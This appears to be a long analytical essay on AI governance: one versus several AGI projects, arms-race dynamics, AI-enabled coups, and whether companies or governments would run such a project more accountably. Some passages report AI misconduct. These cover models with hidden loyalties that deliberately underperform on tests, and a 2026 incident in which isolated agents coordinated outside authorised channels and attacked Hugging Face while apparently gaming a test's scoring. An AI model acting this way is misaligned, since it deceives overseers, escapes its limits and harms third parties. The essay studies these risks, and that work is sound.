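In the rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

Merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety. Companies may look for faults in their competitors' systems or publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell which one is safer.

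Merging Western AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up development, which could make the race less intense because a larger lead leaves more time to slow down later. If the lead grew from seven months to twelve, for example, the project could spend five more months on safety and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of independent innovation could also slow the Western project. And politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to pause development when a pause would be most useful.

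One project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for defending them and probably better help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings, each a possible way in. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to protect the model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has some of the best hackers and the strongest motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

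A single project would more clearly increase the concentration of power. It would control more resources than any one of several competitors and have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, partly because several projects would all have to deal with the same president. These changes would make a coup easier. A single project could still let other companies sell access to its models, or accept limits on its authority. But a monopolist could later reverse a policy of selling access, while a company with competitors has to sell its AI to survive.

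Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress that this is very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might favour centralisation, but only if they also think a merger would reduce the risk substantially, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt. They could also be wrong about security at several companies, about whether regulation can work in such a young field, or about how quickly China could respond.

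They do not think rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. A government that wants control for national security can also get it through defence contracts, without merging the projects.

The quality of the arrangement may matter more than the number of projects. Several companies that need a central body's approval before training much more capable models could be safer than an unaccountable monopoly, and a well-designed central project could be safer than several badly regulated companies. Both arrangements require a competent government, and one that cannot regulate several companies is unlikely to run a single project well.

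### Stopping everyone else

The race model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas the formula for n projects assumes that every project's AI could cause one, even after another project has succeeded. The model's assumption is reasonable if the winner carries out a pivotal act, using its AI to stop all other AI projects.

The usual example is an AI that melts the world's GPUs. Its proponents use it to show how much power would be needed, not as a workable plan. Melting the chips once would only delay other AI projects, because countries would build new factories and regard the team as an enemy. The team would have to prevent anyone from making new chips, which means defeating the world's armed forces or persuading governments to cooperate. The original hope was that a limited AI would be enough, so nobody would have to solve alignment completely beforehand. That hope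 is much weaker if the AI has to be powerful enough to overrule every government safely.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects that intending to shut down everyone else's AI does harm even before anyone acts. A team that wants this ability has to recruit people and build the necessary systems, and other developers and governments will notice. They may panic, and cooperation becomes harder. Critch thinks it is a mistake to weigh only the consequences of the act itself. He would prefer developers to demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He would also like humanity as a whole to prepare ways to destroy hardware in an emergency.

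Defenders of pivotal acts reply that this overestimates what governments can do together. Governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though everyone understands what a plague is and no giant industry pushes for the research. AI is harder to understand and far more profitable. Some defenders think a unilateral attempt is many times more likely to succeed than a multilateral one, even after allowing for the reactions Critch describes. That judgement covers only the chances of success, and it has to be weighed against the damage from failed attempts, which could include a war or the release of a misaligned AI.

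A more moderate reply is that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. By then, others are probably close behind, and regulation has evidently not stopped anyone. The team would still have to weigh the risk that its own AI is misaligned against the risk that someone else builds a worse one while it waits. The race model gives a reason to distrust the team's judgment on this, because a team that hates the thought of a rival succeeding will accept more risk than a neutral judge would.

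The moderate version also leaves much of Critch's problem unsolved, because rivals cannot easily tell a team that would use such power only reluctantly from one that sought it all along. If rivals knew that well-meaning teams were expected to use it, they would have reason to fear any project that took the lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

The same problem is worse between states, which can act on their fears with military force. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China, in the manner of the Manhattan Project. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The argument for racing needs both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make the race extremely dangerous.

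To benefit, a state has to get past three dangers in turn:

- **War.** Nuclear-armed rivals have a reason to attack the project before it finishes. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rivals might hold back because they expect to win themselves, but then the race is close and there is little time for safety.
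- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat great powers would be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it. The rapid progress behind a decisive lead would also leave little time to check whether methods of control still work.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controls the system inside the winning country has the same advantage over fellow citizens as the country has over foreigners. A race to defend liberal democracy could therefore end it at home.

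The American lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights, but securing them gives China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did.

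Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even unreliable verification might create enough trust for restraint.

The conclusion depends on the payoff for winning alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, each state needs to be more than 50 percent confident that the other will hold back before holding back itself. If it is above 10, no amount of trust is enough, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who believe that they can control superintelligence, avoid a war and remain democratic may well put it that high. The main question is therefore whether leaders believe in the three dangers, because otherwise the dangers won't affect their decisions.

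Even a government that takes the danger seriously may race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build superintelligence.

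They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and, until it succeeded, would be separate from the rest of the economy. Both conditions could weaken. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a task that fills a data centre today will need about 4 percent of it in three years. Companies also now use the same models for commercial products and for AI research, so inspectors might struggle to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary business.

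Still, the argument adds a third option to the choice between one project and five, which is to have no superintelligence project for now. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the formula above, n = 0 gives no risk, provided that everybody complies.

### Whether a single project would make worse decisions

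One project and several differ in their incentives and in the number of chances for something to go wrong, and they may also differ in how good their decisions are. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who cannot pass it all on. For example, a shopkeeper knows things that a planning board does not, such as what the neighbourhood wants this week.

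Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more data. They model a firm with N local managers whose headquarters can handle K of their operations at once. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value that the manager could realise alone. With similar managers, central ownership is more efficient if

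λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers, α = 0.5 and a headquarters that can handle five operations, the condition is met when λ exceeds about 3.2. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation can also outperform decentralisation at lower values of λ.

Some evidence supports the general trend. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Information technology helped chains such as Walmart centralize decisions that store managers used to make. These changes happened before transformative AI and had other causes too, so they are weak evidence about what it will do.

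Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about firms and economies, not about how many laboratories should build AI, but their argument suggests that a central project with very good AI could manage resources better than Hayek would have expected. It gives less reason to trust such a project with research on AI safety, because more data processing helps to collect knowledge that somebody already has, and nobody yet knows which method of controlling superintelligence will work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to keep some advantage during turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, and the transition to advanced AI will probably involve all three. They also note that AI does poorly on rare cases with little data, and the first superintelligence would be an extreme example.

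Several projects can try different methods and catch one another's mistakes. Forethought points out that merging them leaves fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A merger might also make it easier to install secret loyalties unnoticed. The formula that counts against having many projects counts in their favour when it is applied to finding flaws. If each of five teams has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw that they share, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 percent.

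This advantage is also weaker when laboratories think alike, because if they make the same mistake, they are all likely to overlook it. Finding a flaw is also not enough if competitive pressure leads companies to ignore it, or if the first unsafe system does irreversible damage before anyone can respond.

A central project could try to keep the benefits of competition by paying independent internal teams to find faults in one another's work and by giving outside researchers access. But the teams would report to the same leadership, and the outside researchers would depend on that leadership for access. A rival with its own frontier model does not need permission to test a competing product or publish what it finds.

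## How AI could let a few leaders rule without the cooperation of others

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. A dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who collect taxes and workers who produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, whoever controlled it would have much less to fear from a refusal. That would make a single AI project more dangerous under bad leaders and remove one of the main pressures that keep decent leaders from abusing their power.

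### Why rulers have needed supporters

Selectorate theory explains how this dependence shapes the way a country is governed. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many voters a leader has to win over. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a few powerful people among them.

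The leader can spend her budget on public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to her supporters. She keeps whatever is left. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, explains that she has to pay her coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting to a rival.

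Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs only ten supporters, she can instead give them $100 each, which they will prefer. If she needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, each would get $20, making the two options equally valuable to them.

A larger selectorate makes a leader's supporters more loyal. A challenger can promise them anything, but once in power he can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate, so a defector's chance of getting a place in it is W/S. That chance is 1 percent if the leader needs ten people out of a selectorate of 1,000, and 50 percent if she needs half the selectorate. Supporters who would almost certainly lose their privileges under anyone else will put up with a lot, so the leader can pay them less and keep more for herself.

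On this theory, the same ruler will govern well or badly depending on whose support he needs. Leopold II, for example, was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he had to work with elected politicians. In the Congo he needed only a small group of henchmen and the force they commanded, and he used them to plunder the country. A single case is weak evidence, but several statistical studies have found that more democratic governments spend proportionately more on public goods.

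A leader's supporters also decide how to respond when the rest of the population revolts. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, models a coalition that can keep the leader and suppress the revolt, remove the leader and suppress the revolt, or let the revolt succeed. In the model, suppression is half as hard if the coalition removes the leader first, because her removal eases much of the anger. Protest therefore works partly by changing the minds of the people who would have to suppress it.

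Melnick and colleagues also find that leaders provide less the longer they stay in power. A new leader doesn't yet know which supporters she can trust, and they know she may replace them, so she has to reward them well. Over the years she removes the ones she distrusts. Fidel Castro, for example, replaced six of his 21 original ministers within about two years. Those who remain feel safe and have more reason to defend the regime, so she can cut public goods and freedoms. This effect is much smaller than that of coalition size, but it is a reason to worry about any temporary authority without a fixed end date.

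### What changes when AI does the work

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that can control robots and outperform top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, including strategy, persuasion and weapons design. No such AI exists today. They think that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of it, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could reduce to less than $1.

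In selectorate theory, automation shrinks the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A leader with $1,000 to spend who needs 100 supporters could give them $10 each, but she provides a public good because they prefer it. If machines replace 20 of them, the other 80 could have $12.50 each, and they still prefer the public good. If machines replace 60, the remaining 40 could have $25 each, and they prefer the money. In this example, government gets worse for everyone else while the leader still needs 40 people. If she eventually needs nobody, she can keep the whole $1,000, and would spend it on schools only if she wanted to.

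A government that depends on its citizens' taxes also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue often become less accountable, and Davidson and colleagues expect revenue from AI companies to have a similar effect.

AI would probably do most of the work for a long period while people still had to repair the power stations and replace the chips. Those people would be part of the winning coalition, and a few irreplaceable engineers could demand a lot in return for their cooperation. Their influence would last until robots could do the repairs.

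The change could be most abrupt in the military. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers all believe it will, because they want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. A minority of the army can therefore sometimes take over a country even when the other soldiers would have preferred the old government. This also helps explain why military coups are so rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well.

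A robot army would have whatever loyalties its makers gave it, so leaders would not need to persuade soldiers to cooperate. Davidson thinks that disloyalty in 10 percent of the robots might be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That default would favour whoever acted first, even though it sounds safe.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

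Davidson and colleagues identify three things about advanced AI that would make coups easier: AI workforces could be openly loyal to one leader, they could be secretly loyal to someone, and a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A head of state and the head of an AI company would have very different opportunities to exploit each one.

Open loyalty mainly helps heads of state. A president can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because weapons have always been under the commander-in-chief's control, and that there is no time for debate while a rival power is arming. A president would not need advice from a highly capable AI to think of this plan. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a robot army answering only to the president would clearly violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he was not sure it would violate the text, which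 was written without robots in mind.

Loyal AI could also replace civil servants, who sometimes refuse improper orders or tell journalists about them. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers selectively against opponents, and each step might be legal.

Even a government that doesn't want to rule alone would have to decide what its automated army should do when a court and a president disagree about the law. Human soldiers can leave that question open until it arises, but an automated army will have some answer built in, perhaps without anyone having thought about it. Strict obedience to the law could have drawbacks too. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and Davidson agreed that an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might prevent too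 much change.

The head of a company can also have openly loyal AI, but only inside the company, where he has wide authority and can replace the engineers most likely to object. He has no comparable authority over the army, so any military AI loyal to him would have to keep that loyalty secret.

Secret loyalty is therefore mainly a danger from companies. An executive whose AI workforce did whatever he asked could have it build successors with a hidden loyalty to him, and those could then build the systems that governments and armies buy. Careful checks at the time of purchase might come too late, because the hidden loyalty would have been introduced inside the company several generations earlier. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception in today's systems as basic and easy to discover.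 They expect both hiding and detection to improve, and they do not claim to know whether detection will keep up.

An executive who secretly made a model loyal to himself would also risk being found out later, if a copy survived and somebody developed a better test. A president who openly demands loyal machines doesn't have this problem. Davidson considers this difference an important reason to think a coup by a head of state could be easier.

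Company leaders are better placed than heads of state to get exclusive access to advanced AI. They have their company's newest models by default, while a head of state has to buy them, demand them or take over the project. Over time, fewer employees may be allowed to use the models without restrictions as the models become more dangerous, and fewer may need to as AI takes over research. Chief executives may be able to exempt themselves from the restrictions, and heads of state may be able to insist on access for national security reasons.

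Exclusive access would probably be most useful for gaining the other two advantages. An executive whose AI was better than any auditor's could hide a loyalty from auditors, and a president could get excellent advice on how to get loyal systems past a reluctant legislature. Davidson told AXRP that he did not know whether exclusive access would be enough on its own. That depends on how much a superintelligent adviser could accomplish while controlling few machines. He expected AI to become very persuasive before it became good at long-range political planning, because it is much harder to give an AI useful feedback on plans that take years to play out.

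Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would never set out to seize power but might do so if they had an easy opportunity. This is a problem for the sequencing claim, because a central project would automatically give its leaders such an opportunity.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup would require a couple of unlikely steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40 percent, which gives 16 percent for both. He also wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company head or a president could carry out a coup. He considered China and Russia more exposed, since their leaders already have much of the power that a US president would first have to accumulate.

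### What happened in 2026

By 2026, developers were already restricting some capabilities to a small set of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Both companies restricted access for safety, and with good reason, since criminals would also have wanted to use these models.

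The same restrictions also create a mild form of exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar for hacking abilities. They would share these first with the people who protect critical systems, and have several parties monitor their use. They would share strategic advice much more widely, because it does less harm when the public has it and more when only one person does. They worry about capabilities that one person can use with nobody watching. A restricted release can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether the restrictions also apply to the chief executive. Competition can also make access less exclusive, as it did when GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos.

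A coup leader also needs AI that is loyal to him, and Filan suggested to Davidson that doubts about this loyalty might deter people from attempting a coup. An AI that can hide its true loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding it from the leader. An executive who was 95 percent sure of his AI's loyalty would still be risking his already pleasant life on a 5 percent chance that the AI would take control of the world.

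Davidson was not convinced. A company's own tests might be far better than outside auditors' tests, so an AI that had learned to fool the auditors might not be able to fool the company. And a company that had already decided to sell the model had presumably accepted the risk that it was misaligned. But he granted that a usurper would probably have to get his AI into the army faster than a cautious company would like, so a company that was seriously worried about misalignment might hold back.

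An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence on how well a developer controls its AI. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

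METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This was one incident under test conditions, and nothing about it suggests that the agents were secretly loyal to anyone or seeking power. But the company took a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company, which makes it hard to be confident that it could direct a robot army.

The incident makes a successful coup less likely if would-be usurpers learn from it, but they may not. Davidson points out that a leader who wrongly trusted his AI could still use it to take over a country, then lose power to it. Hundreds of agents worked together in the incident without a human organiser, which would be very useful to a usurper who could control what they worked on.

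The risk that an AI will stop obeying its leader is a bigger problem for the idea of a trustworthy steward than for a usurper. A usurper needs the AI to obey only until he has won, but a steward who takes charge to make the world safe needs it to obey for years, while it becomes more capable and builds its own successors. The steward also needs to know when it has stopped obeying, and good intentions don't help with either problem.

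### Slow adoption, watchful rivals and the chance of correction

Armies and civil services are slow to adopt new technology, and a takeover that relies on military robots can't happen until the army has them. Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition would speed up adoption, especially in a crisis, and that a coup wouldn't require full automation, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Long before armies have armed robots, a leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances through the traditional methods of winning elections, bringing selective prosecutions and exploiting legal loopholes.

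In the AXRP interview, Davidson conceded more on this point than the original report did. A real military would have hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, rather than identical robot soldiers, and contractors and officers who already worry about Chinese spies would inspect them. He thought it might be impossible to keep a hidden loyalty intact through all of this. These obstacles offer more protection against company heads than against a president, who could ask for loyalty in the specifications.

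Slow adoption of AI by government can also weaken oversight. AI companies are likely to automate their own work sooner than the government does. If so, the officials who supervise them will have weaker tools than the companies do.

Rivals are another obstacle, because competing companies, opposition parties and foreign governments all have strong reasons to notice a power grab. Davidson agrees that a company could not tell its staff about a planned coup and just ask them to keep quiet, but he worries about a later stage, when AI has replaced most of them. In April 2025 he and his colleagues noted that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. A rival with equally good AI might still catch such a model.

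People would usually notice if a president put AI systems loyal to him into one department after another. But his opponents would have to agree on when to stop him, and they might not have long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by imagining the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If AI accelerated events as much as the paper predicts, legislatures and courts would have to respond to an AI-assisted power grab at roughly that pace.

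None of this yet shows that concentrated power would be a lasting catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Handing authority to AI, or to the people who run it, does not by itself meet that definition, because people may still be able to overrule decisions, replace the system or change the institutions. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why all of these would fail.

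Davidson and colleagues argue that past coups have often gone wrong for their leaders because the country still had to function afterwards. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. The officers could not run the country without the people who were fed up with them. With enough AI, they might have been able to run it without those people, and they could have replaced their own supporters too. They would then have had no coalition that could abandon them when a revolt broke out, as a leader's coalition can in Melnick and colleagues' model.

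This explanation is strongest when the AI can do nearly everything and reliably obeys, and much weaker before then. A ruler who still needed human engineers could face a strike, and one whose AI malfunctioned could lose control of it.

Davidson thinks other countries would have little chance of removing a usurper in the country that leads in AI, and that the usurper might be able to dominate the rest of the world. He also expects such a ruler to treat foreigners worse than a democratic United States would. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, but a dictator could force them all to charge as much as foreigners would pay. A usurper in a smaller country would be easier for outsiders to remove, unless he made a deal with a great power to leave him in place.

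## Whether a company or a government would be more accountable

Once machines can replace most of a leader's supporters, any remaining restraint has to come from rules and from people who can enforce them. We can compare a company and a government as candidates to run a central project by asking the same four questions about each: who can remove the leaders, who can see what they do, whose interests they must serve, and what force they command. This is fairer than comparing one at its best with the other at its worst, as people debating the choice tend to do. The leaders' character matters too, but these questions apply whoever the leaders are.

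| | Who can remove the leaders | Who can see what they do | Whose interests they must serve | What force they command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a few private owners | The board and the main shareholders | Directors, staff, and courts if someone sues | Investors and customers | None, apart from what its AI can do |
| Company open to investors worldwide | Shareholders, by number of votes | The same people, plus readers of stock-market filings | Investors in many countries | None, apart from what its AI can do |
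| Company half owned by the state | A board split between officials and private owners | Officials as well as directors and staff | Investors and taxpayers | None of its own, but a state is its partner |
| Government project in a democracy | Voters at elections, or the legislature | Officials with clearance and some legislators | Citizens of one country | Army, police and intelligence services |
| Several companies under a regulator | Each company's board | Rivals and the regulator | Customers, who can go elsewhere | None, apart from what each one's AI can do |

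A company is easier to hold to account because it has no force of its own, so its government can stop it. But a company that used its AI to shut down rival projects, as the sequencing claim requires, would have such force. The table also assumes that the AI obeys whoever the rules put in charge, but a board achieves little by dismissing a chief executive if the company's AI still follows his orders.

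### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up should handle superintelligence, and compared letting one do so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the American government to take charge within a few years, perhaps through arrangements more like its contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalisation. He thought only a state could protect the model weights from Chinese spies. He also trusted the goodwill of a company's chief executive less than a constitution, courts and a military chain of command, which have restrained powerful Americans for over two centuries.

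In a related argument, Forethought says that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power. If a company trains its AGI to obey the chief executive, the likely result is autocracy. If the AGI answers to the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or start ignoring them. Even if everyone followed the rules, the largest shareholders, a small fraction of society, would end up governing the world. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while extending the vote to everyone on Earth multiplies it by only another 80. Some company leaders are sympathetic to a public project. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

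These are good reasons to worry about a company but weaker reasons to trust a government. Americans elect a president every four years, so an intelligence explosion that took only months could begin and end between two elections. Congress can remove a president sooner, but only if two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, which has never happened.

Elected representatives may not know what a secret project is doing. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and they got very little information. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

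A government project would also put the AI and the army under the same person. If a company builds the AI, a president who wants to misuse it first has to get the company to cooperate. Forethought prefers a project run jointly by several democracies, partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

### The case for private ownership under ordinary law

Bostrom would rather keep AGI in companies and let people worldwide invest in them. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's safety rules. Foreign states and citizens can buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government can ban dangerous products, and can halt development until a company meets safety standards. But it promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company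 could also spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

Today's arrangements already roughly resemble this model, which Bostrom counts as an advantage. Property law is long established, and powerful people have a stake in it, so it may hold up better during an intelligence explosion than a newly created institution. Rival countries that own part of the leading company may also be less willing to join a risky race against it.

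Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they all owned equal shares of the project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is very unequal but slightly less so.

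However, his calculation is about how people share the profits, and accountability depends more on how they share the votes. In Bostrom's example company, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the shares and everyone else had ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. But founders of technology companies like to keep control, and Mark Zuckerberg does so at Meta through shares with ten votes each.

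The promise not to seize the company is a more serious weakness. The threat of seizure is an important check on a company that grows too powerful, and Bostrom would make seizure as difficult as the law allows. The government would still have its regulatory powers, which are probably enough to control a company that obeys the law, but perhaps not one whose AI has made it stronger than the regulator.

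### Two tests of corporate self-restraint

In 2023 OpenAI had an unusual safeguard, a non-profit board that controlled the company, could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

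The directors could legally remove the company's leader, but they needed the staff and investors to accept the decision. The case supports Forethought's doubts about boards. It also suggests that employees have a lot of influence, which they would lose if AI did their work. A future board might then find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, because nobody could walk out in protest, or find it impossible, because the AI obeyed the chief executive instead. The result would depend on whose instructions the company had trained the AI to follow.

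A company can also try to restrain itself with a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is against its interests, and Anthropic could rewrite the pledge without anyone else's consent. A monopolist could not cite competition as a reason to drop such a pledge, but it might find another reason.

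### Public ownership

People who trust neither private owners nor corporate promises often want the public to own AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in stock. He argues that these companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions that hurt citizens. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the stock, make direct payments to Americans, and later help provide health care, education and housing.

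Sanders cites Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The funds are good evidence that a state can share the income from a resource, but neither exists to supervise a dangerous technology. Board seats would give officials a much better view of what a company is doing. They would also give the government a conflict of interest, because strict safety rules that reduced the company's profits would also reduce the fund's payments to voters.

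Other politicians and executives like parts of the idea. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman asked to meet Sanders in June 2026 and told him that he also wanted the public to have equity, though not 50 percent. President Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public. His administration had already bought 10 percent of Intel, and Meyerson (2026) lists deals, some unfinished, with U.S. Steel, Westinghouse and about 15 companies in rare earths and quantum computing. Meyerson also recalls the socialist Michael Harrington saying, "any idiot can nationalize a company. The question is, can he socialize a company?" A state can own all of a company's shares without giving citizens any more say in what the company does.

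By the autumn, some writers wanted to go further. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recommend a takeover if investors lose faith in the two companies. They observe that the founders of both set out to protect AI from corporate incentives and then gave in to them. In Italy, the Five Star Movement called for "state-run artificial intelligence". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that this confuses state control with technological independence, since private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian rules.

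Nationalisation has opponents on both the left and the right. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the proposals as the latest of the calls for central control that have followed every major technological revolution. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that bosses use AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter this. Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026).

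NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects AI companies might want the government to take them over. If a product can do unlimited damage, its maker faces unlimited liability, and Karp said the only way to deal with this is to go to the government and say "Nationalise us, please". He was guessing at other people's motives, but he identified a real drawback of public ownership. Lawsuits let outsiders find out what a company has done and make it pay, and governments are usually harder to sue.

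### When a company refuses its government

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) is the best evidence so far of how a developer and a state can restrain each other. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the department's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the department did not treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

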